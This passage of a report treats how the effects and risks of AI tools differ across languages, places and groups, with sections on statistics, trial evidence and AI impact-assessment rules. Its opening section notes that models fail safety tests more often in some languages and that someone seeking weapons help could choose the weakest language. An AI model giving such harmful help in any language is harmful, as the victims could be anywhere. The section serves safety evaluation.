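If a model fails 1% of safety tests in its main language and 10% in a second language, which 5% of its users write in, its average failure rate across users is 1.45%. That looks close to the rate in the main language, but users of the second language face ten times the risk. If real requests resemble the tests and everyone uses the model equally often, a million requests would lead to 14,500 failures, and about a third of them (5,000) would happen to the 5% of users who write in the second language.

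| Situation | Main language | Second language | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 10% | 1.45% |
| Developer halves failures in the main language | 0.5% | 10% | 0.98% |
| Developer halves failures in the second language | 1% | 5% | 1.20% |
| Second language grows to 20% of traffic | 1% | 10% | 2.80% |

A developer who wanted only to lower the pooled failure rate would first halve the main language's 1% rate, even though users of the second language, whose rate is 10%, would then face twenty times the risk of everyone else. Starting with the main language prevents more failures in total if both rates take the same effort to halve. But halving the 10% rate may take much less effort, since the problems that are easiest to fix are probably still there.

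The last row matters because traffic can change quickly. Data from Daepp and Slaughter suggest that a language's share of traffic may be small partly because the model handles it badly and people write in English instead. If the model becomes more fluent in that language and those people switch to it, the pooled failure rate could nearly double even if the model remains exactly as safe in each language as before.

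Choosing test prompts in proportion to traffic makes the problem harder to detect. A test with 200 prompts would include only ten in the second language, with a 35% chance of seeing no failures among them. To measure the risk in each language, evaluators need a reasonably large sample in every language, whatever its traffic. They can then weight the results by traffic to estimate the total number of failures.

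### Dangers that cross borders

For some dangers, the average is the wrong figure even with accurate traffic data. If a model gives someone useful help with a biological weapon, the victims could be anywhere, and they need not speak the language of the request. A person who wants that help can also choose which language to use. The relevant figure is then the highest failure rate in any language:

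$$R=\max_L f_L$$

In the example, that is 10%, and it would stay 10% even if only one user in a million wrote in the second language. This gives English speakers a reason to care about safety tests in Swahili or Telugu. The international network's guidance similarly suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

The maximum can overstate the danger, because an unsafe answer is not always useful. Vij and colleagues found more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, and a model that makes basic errors in a language may also give bad technical advice in it. Evaluators should therefore check whether a harmful answer would help someone cause harm. Developers shouldn't rely on these errors to limit harm, because that protection will weaken as models become more fluent.

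The highest failure rate measured across languages is also sensitive to chance. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2% in each of 60 languages, and evaluators try 75 prompts in each. There is about a 65% chance that at least one language will show five or more failures, a rate of at least 6.7%. Evaluators can check for this by retesting the languages that look worst with new prompts. They should include English in the comparison, since it was the weakest language for some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

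## How well a result from one place predicts another

*Transporting a result* means using an effect measured in one place to predict the effect in another. A town or school considering a new technology rarely has its own trial, so it has to transport a result from elsewhere, even if only by assuming that a published average will apply. Researchers have better methods, but these can correct only for measured differences between places.

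### Reweighting by type

If a trial measured the effect on each type of person or business, researchers can recalculate the average for a place with a different mix:

$$\tau_{\text{target}}=\sum_g p_g\,\tau_g$$

Here *p* is the share of type *g* in the target place, and *τ* is the measured effect on that type. Suppose that in a capital city trial, an AI bookkeeping tool raises profits by 10% in established shops and lowers them by 5% in new ones. We want to predict its effect in a small town where most shops are new.

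| | Measured effect | Share in the trial | Share in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established shops | +10% | 60% | 20% |
| New shops | −5% | 40% | 80% |
| Average effect | | +4% | −2% |

The town should expect a loss of 2%, although the trial found an average gain of 4%. The town's figure is also less certain, because it depends mostly on new shops and the trial had fewer of those. If profits vary equally in both types of shop, the trial would have needed about 1.7 times as many shops to estimate the town's average as precisely as it estimated its own.

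The calculation works only if the trial recorded every feature that changes the effect and differs between the two places. If the tool needs steady electricity and the town has frequent blackouts, even its established shops may gain nothing.

The trial must also have included every type of business in the town. Suppose the town has 20% established shops, 50% new shops and 30% market stalls, and the trial had no stalls. The two types of shop together contribute −0.5 percentage points to the town's average effect. If the effect on stalls could be anything from −10% to +10%, the town's average could be from −3.5% to +2.5%.

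Finally, both places have to use the same technology, which is hard to ensure with AI products because developers often replace the underlying model within months. How a place introduces the product also matters. At Penda Health, for example, clinicians ignored an assistant that they had to open themselves.

### Which differences to adjust for

Adjusting for every recorded difference between two places can make a prediction worse. Suppose an app helps young people more than old people, and the trial recorded how well people spoke English but not their age. In the trial city, young people speak better English. If the target city has fewer English speakers because its people are older, the app will help less there. If its people are equally young but its schools teach less English, the app will help just as much, and reweighting the trial results by English would make the prediction too low.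 A researcher who has data only on English can't tell which case applies.

*External Validity* (2015) sets out Pearl and Bareinboim's method for using trial results from one place to predict an effect in another. Researchers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and mark where the two places differ. They then apply a set of rules to determine whether the trial results, combined with observational data from the target place, are enough to calculate the effect there, and which formula to use. Pearl and Bareinboim's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) turns the rules into a procedure that either produces a formula or shows that the diagram does not allow one.

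The method also covers features that the technology itself changes, such as how often people use it. In the trial of AI scribes, using Nabla may have cut note-writing time by around 30%. A hospital that found in a short test that its doctors used Nabla in 60% of visits could predict a cut of about 18%. This assumes that access affects note-writing time only through use, and that Nabla saves as much time in the additional visits.

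The prediction is only as accurate as the diagram, which people draw from what they know about the two places. Two experts who disagree about whether electricity matters will draw different diagrams and may get different predictions, but they will know what to investigate.

### Pulling estimates toward the common mean

Reweighting takes each measured effect at face value, but every estimate is partly luck. When several places have run trials of the same thing, researchers can use *partial pooling*, which pulls each place's estimate toward the mean of all of them. Less certain estimates move further:

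$$\tilde\tau_k=\omega_k\bar\tau+(1-\omega_k)\hat\tau_k,\qquad \omega_k=\frac{s_k^2}{s_k^2+\sigma_\tau^2}$$

In the first formula, $\hat\tau_k$ is the estimate from place *k*, $\bar\tau$ is the common mean and $\omega_k$ is the weight on that mean. The weight depends on the estimate's standard error, $s_k$, and the standard deviation of the true effects across places, $\sigma_\tau$. Suppose the common mean is +5 and $\sigma_\tau$ is 5.

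| Place | Its own estimate | Standard error | Weight on the common mean | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +25 | 10 | 80% | +9 |
| B | +25 | 2.5 | 20% | +21 |

Both places reported the same effect, but A's trial was so imprecise that much of its result was probably luck. Researchers estimate $\sigma_\tau$ from the trials themselves. If the results vary no more than expected from their standard errors, there is little evidence of real differences between places, and all the estimates move close to the mean. If the results vary much more than that, each place's estimate stays close to its own result.

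### Seven trials of microcredit

*Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) applied partial pooling to seven randomized trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). The trials had reported quite different effects, and some economists had concluded that the result of one trial was little help in predicting the results of the others or the effect of microcredit anywhere else. The table shows the results from Meager's appendix for household business profits, in dollars per two weeks, adjusted for local prices.

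| Country | Average profit without the extra access to loans | Effect after partial pooling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 13 | −0.8 | −11 to 8 |
| Mongolia | −1 | −0.3 | −0.8 to 0.1 |
| Ethiopia | 14 | +5.3 | −5 to 18 |
| India | 34 | +8.1 | −5 to 27 |
| Morocco | 85 | +9.0 | −4 to 28 |
| Bosnia | 111 | +11.3 | −5 to 40 |
| Philippines | 405 | +15.0 | −12 to 71 |

The average effect was a gain of about $7, with an interval from −$3 to $24. The trials with the largest effects tended to be the least precise, so pooling reduced their estimates the most. Meager estimates that about 60% of the original variation between trials was due to chance. That figure is an average across six outcomes and three measures of this share. The most conventional measure gives an average of about 42%, so chance explains much of the variation but perhaps not most of it.

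How similar the effects are also depends on how they are measured. In dollars, the Philippine estimate is about three times the Ethiopian one, but as a share of typical profits, it is about 4%, compared with 38% in Ethiopia.

Average business revenue in Mongolia was about $1 every two weeks, compared with $26 in Ethiopia. The Mongolian figure looks too low and may be an error in units. The average effect rises to $11 if Mongolia is excluded and falls to $4 if Bosnia is excluded.

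A government considering microcredit needs a prediction for its own country, and that prediction is less certain than the estimate of the average effect. By Meager's estimates, microcredit in a new country has a one-in-four chance of lowering profits and a one-in-four chance of raising them by more than $11. The 95% interval for the prediction runs from −$16 to $40, about three times as wide as the interval from combining all the data. The prediction applies only if there is no reason to expect the new country to differ in a particular direction from the seven studied.

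Researchers can also use several trials to check a subgroup result. In India, they had found a large and statistically significant gain among households that already ran a business. Meager tested the same split in the other countries with suitable data. Households without an earlier business gained almost no profit anywhere. The additional effect for households with an earlier business ranged from a loss of $22 to a gain of $68, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2015). The Indian result was a poor guide to other countries, although most of the real variation seems to come from households that already had a business.

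Meager could not establish why the countries differed. With seven trials and eight features, such as interest rates and loan sizes, many explanations fit the results perfectly. In Meager's tests, the features had almost no power to predict the result of a trial left out of the analysis.

### The record across development programmes

*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) examined many more programmes and found much larger differences. According to *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, the data covered 635 papers and 20 types of programme, such as bed nets and school meals. When one study's result was used to predict whether a similar study would find a gain or a loss, the prediction was right 61% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Predictions of the effect's size were typically wrong by about 249%.

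Some effects were much easier to predict. In slides from 2019, Vivalt reported that predictions of an effect's direction were right at least 90% of the time for the effects of bed nets on malaria, text-message reminders on attendance, and conditional cash transfers on school enrolment. For most outcomes of microfinance, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. This can happen even without large differences between places, because if the true effect is close to zero everywhere, small differences and ordinary noise are enough to change the sign of the estimate.

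Vivalt attributed only 9% of the variation between studies to chance, far below Meager's figure. The two figures are compatible because the share due to chance depends on how precise the studies are as well as on how much effects differ. Business profits are so erratic that even large trials measure them imprecisely. Vivalt also included studies that were not randomized, and programmes with the same name can differ a great deal. For example, two school meal programmes may serve different food to children of different ages.

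### Why willing partners mislead

Government-run programmes had smaller effects in Vivalt's data than those run by academics or charities. *Generalisability* also summarises DellaVigna and Linos (2022), which found a similar gap for "nudges", small changes such as rewording a letter. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the letter asked by 8.7 percentage points on average. In 126 trials by two American units that work with government, the average was 1.4 points. About 70% of the gap came from journals' preference for striking results, made worse by small trials.

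In an American energy-saving programme, the company Opower mailed households reports that compared their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, it had run 111 randomized trials with 8.6 million households. Researchers had the results of every trial, so selective publication can't explain the findings. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used detailed data from the first ten sites, with 508,000 households, to predict the effects at the other 101.

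The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, even after Allcott reweighted the results to adjust for measured differences between households. News reports had credited the programme with savings of around 2%, so the error was a fifth to a third of that.

The early sites were untypical in ways that affected the result:

- Electricity companies often began with the households that used the most energy, which also responded most, and added others later.
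- Richer and more environmentalist areas adopted the programme sooner, and their residents responded more.
- Many companies owned by investors joined only after seeing others' results or facing stricter conservation rules, and their customers responded less.

An earlier experiment, with about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, had found effects three to six times as large as those at the first ten sites. Partial pooling would not have corrected the overestimate, because it pulls estimates toward the mean of the places studied, and that mean was too high. Allcott doubts that even 111 trials allow an unbiased prediction for the whole country. The trials were still a better guide than non-randomized comparisons of participants and non-participants at the same site.

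Trial sites can be unrepresentative even when everyone acts in good faith, because it makes sense to start where a programme will do most good, and trials need partners who can run them. When American officials approached 200 job-training centres about a trial in the 1980s, only 16 agreed. Hospitals that host clinical trials are larger and better equipped than others. After two successful trials of one artery operation, its use nearly doubled, and death rates were higher at hospitals that had not taken part in the trials.

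Pilots of AI tools usually rely on schools, clinics or firms that volunteer, or on individuals who answer an advertisement, as in the Kenyan trial of an AI adviser. The results then describe places with keen managers and working equipment, which can make a tool look more useful than it would be elsewhere. It can also look less useful, because a well-run clinic may have few errors left for an AI to prevent. A developer could learn more by listing all the places where it hopes to deploy the tool and choosing pilot sites from the list at random. If some refuse, it can at least record how they differ from those that accept, and offer enough help to persuade some of them to join.

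### The sample needed to find a difference

Measuring how an effect varies takes far more data than measuring its average. Suppose a trial has *N* people, half of whom get the technology, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome. The estimated average effect is the gap between two groups of *N*/2, so its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}=\frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

Now split the same people into two equal halves, such as city and countryside, and estimate the effect in each. Each estimate uses half as many people, so its variance doubles to 8*σ*²/*N*. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances:

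$$\frac{8\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{8\sigma^2}{N}=\frac{16\sigma^2}{N}$$

This is four times the variance of the average effect, so the trial needs four times as many people to estimate the difference equally well. If the difference is only half as large as the average effect, the standard error has to halve too. That requires another fourfold increase, or sixteen times the original sample. With an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the numbers are:

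| What the trial has to detect | Size | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.2 SD | 780 |
| Difference between two halves | 0.2 SD | 3,100 |
| Difference between two halves | 0.1 SD | 12,500 |

The statistician Andrew Gelman popularised the last case in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Statisticians call such a difference an "interaction". A trial with only 780 people would have about an 11% chance of detecting the difference of 0.1 SD. Any statistically significant estimate would be at least 2.8 times the size of the true difference, and it could have the wrong sign.

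The trial needs even more people when one group is small. If it compares a 10% minority with everyone else, detecting a 0.2 SD difference between the effects in the two groups takes about 8,700 people. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* stresses that the sample needed depends on the shape of the difference, and a complete reversal takes fewer people to detect. If a tool raises scores by 0.2 SD in one half of the sample and lowers them by 0.2 SD in the other, the effects differ by 0.4 SD, and 780 people are enough.

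All these figures are numbers of people. When the feature belongs to a whole city, such as its size or public transport, researchers need more cities, because adding residents of the same few cities helps very little.

### Letting a program search for differences

Researchers often don't know in advance which features matter. A *causal forest* (Wager and Athey, 2018) searches for them automatically. It builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data. Each tree splits people by features such as age or income wherever the split best separates large effects from small ones. It then estimates the effect in each group using data from people who weren't used to choose the splits, so that fitting noise doesn't exaggerate the estimate. Averaging over the trees predicts the effect for people with a given set of features.

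A causal forest can find combinations that nobody thought to test, such as a tool that helps only young shopkeepers in large towns. It can't use features that nobody recorded, and it needs at least as much data as a planned comparison. A sensible check is to predict the effects for people whose data the forest has not used, then see whether the technology did more for those with the highest predictions.

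### When everyone adopts

A trial usually gives a technology to a small share of the people in a market. If those people gain at the expense of others, the effect will change as more people adopt the technology. For example, if an AI marketing tool makes one shop 20% more attractive to customers but total spending in the town stays the same, the shop's extra sales come from its competitors, and its advantage will shrink as they adopt the tool too.

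| Shops with the tool | Change in their sales | Change in other shops' sales | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +17.6% | −2.0% | 20% |
| 50% | +9.1% | −9.1% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | No others left | None to measure |

A trial comparing shops with and without the tool would find a 20% advantage in either of the first two rows, even though the town's total sales never change. Once every shop has the tool, each sells what it did before and is worse off by whatever it pays for the tool. Reweighting cannot correct this, because it assumes that the effect on one shop doesn't depend on how many others have the tool.

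Wages can change for a similar reason. If an AI assistant lets trainees do the work of experienced technicians, the first trainees to get it may earn much more. Once every trainee has it, employers have many more people to choose from, and pay for that work may fall, even for technicians who never use the assistant. But lower costs may reduce prices and attract enough new customers to support pay and jobs.

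Gains can last after a technology is widely adopted if it creates value instead of moving customers between businesses. In Kerala, for example, phones reduced the waste of fish.

Researchers can measure these effects by randomizing whole areas as well as people. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, varied the share of young jobseekers who were offered help across 235 areas of France. Those who got help found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of jobseekers who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. A trial within a single area would have overstated the benefit by comparing those who got help with jobseekers who were worse off because of the program. Randomizing areas requires many areas as well as many people, because the number of areas limits the precision of the results.

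## Impact assessments that account for local differences

An impact assessment, made before or during deployment, is a structured account of whom a system will affect and how. Some governments now require one for certain uses of AI. The existing rules mostly require a description of possible harms, and none of the five below clearly requires measuring whether effects differ between groups or places.

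### What the rules require

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some *deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system, to assess a "high-risk" system's impact on people's fundamental rights before first use. This requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the deployer must list the groups its use is likely to affect "in the specific context", the risks to each, and what it will do if harm occurs. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that summer delayed it to 2 December 2027.

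A new location doesn't automatically require a new assessment. Deployers can rely on an earlier one "in similar cases", a phrase the article does not define. A bank might argue that two cities are similar because it uses the same software in both, even if the borrowers are very different. The amended Act also exempts most systems on the EU market before December 2027, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could apparently start using an exempt credit-scoring program in a new country in 2029 without any assessment. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

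The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire for federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as who gets a benefit. Departments complete it when they start designing a system and again before they use it, then publish the results. The answers to 65 questions about risk place the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. Some questions concern how well the system works for different kinds of clients.

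The scoring has a weakness because departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets less credit, but for questions about risk it makes the system look safer. A project with 90 of the 169 possible risk points scores 53%, which is Level III ("high impact"). If it got seven fewer points because the department didn't know some answers, it would score 49% and drop to Level II. A department that never checked how its system treats rural clients could therefore get a lower risk score than one that checked and found a problem.

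In a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, the White House's budget office (OMB) required federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before deploying it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must compare the expected benefit with their existing process, but can use "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". They must also test the system, get a review from someone who did not help develop it, and name the official who accepts the risk.

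The American rules exempt small, short pilots if an agency's chief AI officer approves them. In Canada, any pilot that contributes to decisions about real clients needs an assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The American exemption makes it easier to try new tools. But a pilot is the easiest time to find out who gains and who loses, and an agency that skips the assessment may not collect the data needed to tell.

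The other two sets of rules are voluntary. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the HUDERIA method in 2024. Users of the method analyse the context in which a system will operate, consult the people it may affect, grade possible harms by scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and plan how to prevent them. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives similar guidance to any organisation that develops or uses AI. It recommends recording the places and languages in which a system will operate.

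| Rules | Who must assess | Groups and places | Measure or describe | New site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, public services, users of AI for credit scoring and some insurance | Must name groups in the context of use | Describe | New assessment unless the case is "similar" |
| Canada's questionnaire | Federal departments | Asks about clients, not specifically about places | Score the answers | Update if the affected population changes |
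| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies using high-impact AI | No required list of either | Either | Reassess if the new context significantly changes the impact |
| HUDERIA | Nobody | Both | Describe and grade | Review when the context changes |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody | Both | Either | Review when the context changes |

### How completed assessments have turned out

There is very little evidence on whether these assessments predict or prevent harm. Nobody has yet had to complete one under Article 27. In November 2026 the EU published a draft questionnaire and asked deployers to try it on their own systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Comments are open until 15 January 2027.

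The EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA, 2025) found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) explains that these findings come from interviews in fields such as education, employment and policing. They therefore can't show how common the problem is.

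Canada has published completed assessments, but these are mostly forecasts. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that ranks employment insurance cases so that officers can handle the most important ones first. The department expected a smaller backlog and better service. Judging the assessment would require checking whether the backlog shrank and whether claimants in some regions waited longer than before. Canada amended its rules in 2025 to strengthen testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. These changes could make such checks easier.

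### Assessing a phone-based business adviser

Suppose a charity wants to offer an AI business adviser by phone to 20,000 small business owners in 60 districts. Article 27 probably wouldn't apply even in the EU, because general business advice is not on the Act's high-risk list. The Canadian and American rules cover only government, so the charity would be doing the assessment by choice.

It would start by listing the features most likely to change the adviser's effect, and record them before launch.

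| Feature | Why it might matter | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier profits | In the Kenyan trial, weaker owners lost money and stronger ones may have gained | Profit in each of the last three months |
| Savings | An owner with no savings may not survive one bad decision | Cash available in an emergency |
| Language | The model may give worse advice in some languages | The language the owner uses for business |
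| Phone service | Owners can't use the adviser without it | Hours without a signal each week |
| Nearby competitors | One owner's new customers may come from another | Number of similar businesses nearby |

Pilot districts should differ in local conditions. The charity could divide the 60 districts into four types, according to whether they are urban or rural and whether the model handles the main language well or badly. It could then pick six districts of each type at random, launch the adviser in three and delay it in the other three. Within the launch districts, a random half of the participating owners would get the adviser. If the owners without it did worse than owners in the waiting districts, that would suggest that the adviser's users were taking their customers.

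With 100 owners in each district, the pilot would have 2,400 participants. Earlier profits and savings vary within every district, so researchers could learn a fair amount about those. They would learn much less about types of place, because the pilot has only six districts of each type.

**Recording use.** Suppose access to the adviser lowers average profits by 2% in two districts, but 80% of owners with access use it in the first district and only 20% in the second. If the adviser affects only its users, their profits fall by an average of 2.5% in the first district and 10% in the second. A campaign that raised use in the second district to 80% could increase the average loss there to 8%, if new users responded like existing ones. The charity would miss this danger if it recorded only who had access.

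Before seeing any results, the charity should name the groups it will report on, such as weaker and stronger owners in urban and rural districts, and say how much harm would stop the expansion. It might choose a 5% fall in any group's profits over six months, but it still has to decide how to treat uncertain results. The table compares two possible rules, assuming that each group's estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is about what the Kenyan trial achieved for weaker owners.

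| Rule for each group | Chance of holding back a group that would gain 3% | Chance of expanding to a group that would lose 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Expand unless the loss is statistically significant | Under 1% | 24% |
| Expand only if the 95% interval excludes a loss of more than 5% | 24% | Under 1% |

The stricter rule protects people much better, but if all four groups would gain 3%, it would let the charity expand to all of them only about a third of the time. The charity could reasonably use the looser rule to decide whether to continue the pilot, and the stricter one before offering the adviser to thousands more people. When the result for one group is unclear, it can extend the pilot for that group while expanding to others.

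After the launch, the charity could expand to the remaining districts in a random order, so that those still waiting provide a comparison. It should keep surveying profits, because the effect may change as more competitors get the adviser. It should also record which version of the model each owner used and repeat at least a small trial when the developer replaces the model. Complaints can reveal a problem sooner than surveys, but owners may not realise that bad advice caused their losses.

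### When one group gains and another loses

Suppose profits rise by 15% in one group and fall by 10% in the other. The charity could seek the largest total gain, require those who gain to compensate those who lose, or refuse to cause serious harm to the worst-affected group. These rules often lead to different decisions. The table takes one owner from each group and treats a loss of more than 5% as serious.

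| Monthly profits before the adviser | Largest total gain | Gain with compensation | No serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both earn $100 | Expand (+$15 − $10 = +$5) | Expand if the gainer pays the loser $10 | Do not expand |
| Gainer earns $200, loser $50 | Expand (+$30 − $5 = +$25) | Expand if the gainer pays the loser $5 | Do not expand |
| Gainer earns $50, loser $200 | Do not expand (+$7.50 − $20 = −$12.50) | Do not expand, because the gain can't cover the loss | Do not expand |

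The main argument for choosing the option with the largest total benefit is that most people should benefit overall across many decisions, if each decision harms different people. The argument is weak when the same people keep losing. If struggling business owners are worse at judging AI advice, they may also lose from later AI tools.

Adding up dollars also favours people who already have more money. The adviser scores highest under the total rule when the richer owner gains and the poorer one loses. One answer is to give more weight to a poor person's dollar. If the weight is inversely proportional to income, the rule counts percentage changes in income. The adviser then passes in all three rows, so weighting doesn't necessarily protect the people who lose.

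Compensation may be fairer, but only if someone actually pays it. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests of whether the winners from a change *could* compensate the losers. If making the payments costs nothing, these tests give the same answers here as the total rule, and they leave the losers no better off. Actually paying the losers is difficult because the charity can't tell which owners lost money due to the adviser and which would have had a bad year anyway. It could pay everyone in the losing group, but in the first row this works only if running the scheme costs less than $5 for each pair of owners.

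The rule against causing serious harm is the only one of these that always protects the losing group here, but it can block a tool that helps a million people because it hurts a few hundred. The result depends on how finely the charity divides people, since with small enough groups, at least one will nearly always appear to lose. The worst-affected group may not be poor. If the adviser helps market traders buy more cheaply, the biggest losers may be rich wholesalers, whose profits few charities would want to protect.

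Before choosing a rule, the charity should find out why the second group loses. If its members lose by following bad advice, the charity can offer the adviser only to the owners who gain, or redesign it for the others. If the groups are the same size and every owner earns $100, limiting the adviser to those who gain raises the net gain from $5 to $15 per pair of owners and harms nobody. If the second group is instead losing customers to owners who have the adviser, keeping it from them won't help and may make things worse. The charity would then have to weigh one group's gains against the other's losses, and limiting losses among poor owners seems a better starting point than maximising a total that mostly reflects the incomes of richer ones.

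The official methods also differ in whether they let one harm offset another. Canada's questionnaire adds up points from every area of risk. A system with the maximum 52 points for its impact, and none elsewhere, would score only 31%, which is Level II ("moderate impact"). *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately and does not average the results across rights, so a small risk to privacy can't hide a large risk of discrimination. The method could still hide differences between groups if the assessor gives each right a single rating for everyone.

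### Cost, small samples and privacy

Assessments cost money and delay useful tools. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the recent changes only postponed the problem. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards companies need, and had published only one standard by October 2026. Without these standards, companies have to guess what will satisfy regulators, which probably raises their costs.

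*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that complying with the Act, which involves more than an impact assessment, costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. If an assessment alone cost €40,400, that would be about €2 for each of the charity's 20,000 owners but about €200 per user for a project with 200 users, so small projects need a shorter assessment or one they can share.

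The cost of delay depends on who would gain and who would lose. Suppose half of the 20,000 owners would gain $15 a month and the other half would lose $10 a month. Waiting six months would cost the first group $900,000 and save the second $600,000, a net cost of $300,000, so critics are right that caution can be expensive. But the charity doesn't know these numbers before the pilot, and the losses could easily be larger than the gains. A staged launch lets some owners benefit while the charity finds out.

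Small samples are a harder problem to solve, especially when disadvantages combine, as they might for a poor rural woman who speaks a minority language. Four yes-or-no features make 16 groups, so a pilot of 2,400 people would have an average of only 150 in each. The charity should test only a few differences and report the uncertainty in each. For smaller groups, it can interview people to find problems that the statistics would not show. Such consultation is optional in the EU, where *Recital 96* (AI Act Service Desk) says only that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines how well Article 27's approach suits cases of combined disadvantages.

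Measuring effects by group also means collecting personal data. Under the amended AI Act, organisations may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias if other data would not work. They must protect the data, keep other parties from seeing it and delete it afterwards. These conditions are sensible, but they make it hard for deployers to combine their records. Deployers could instead share each group's estimated effect and standard error, provided no group is so small that the figures identify someone. Many features that matter to the adviser, such as earlier profits and phone service, are not legally sensitive, though ordinary privacy law still applies to them.

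### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

A developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. It may not know that a charity is using the model to advise business owners, let alone whether those owners have savings. The charity knows its users but can't easily find out how the model behaves in 20 languages, or what went wrong when someone else tried the same thing. It makes sense to give each part of an impact assessment to whichever of them can do it more easily and accurately.

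The developer should test the model in the languages it offers, tell deployers about known failures, provide a way to record use, and give notice before replacing the model. The deployer should identify the people affected, collect data on them before launch, choose the pilot sites, and decide what harm would stop the expansion. In a second city, the deployer can reuse the developer's technical tests but should redo the local parts of the assessment. Hospitals that use Epic's sepsis alert already need something like this division of work, since each has to set its own threshold.

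The AI Act takes a similar approach when someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one and becomes its new provider. The original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. But it is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption protects developers from responsibility for uses they never wanted, but it could also encourage them to add a standard disclaimer. A small organisation that ignored the disclaimer would then have to assess a system it knows little about.

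Someone also needs to combine results from different deployments. Suppose ten charities each run a pilot, and each finds that profits among weaker owners fell by 4%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. None of these results is statistically significant, so each charity might reasonably continue. If the true effect is the same everywhere, the combined estimate is still a 4% fall, but its 95% confidence interval is a fall of between 1.5% and 6.5%, which excludes zero.

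The developer is often the only organisation in contact with all ten, but it has a commercial reason not to look closely. A regulator or a common funder could do so instead. EU deployers will have to send their completed questionnaires to national authorities, which would give the authorities records in a common format. But Article 27 requires the assessment before first use, so the authorities would also need to collect measured results afterwards.
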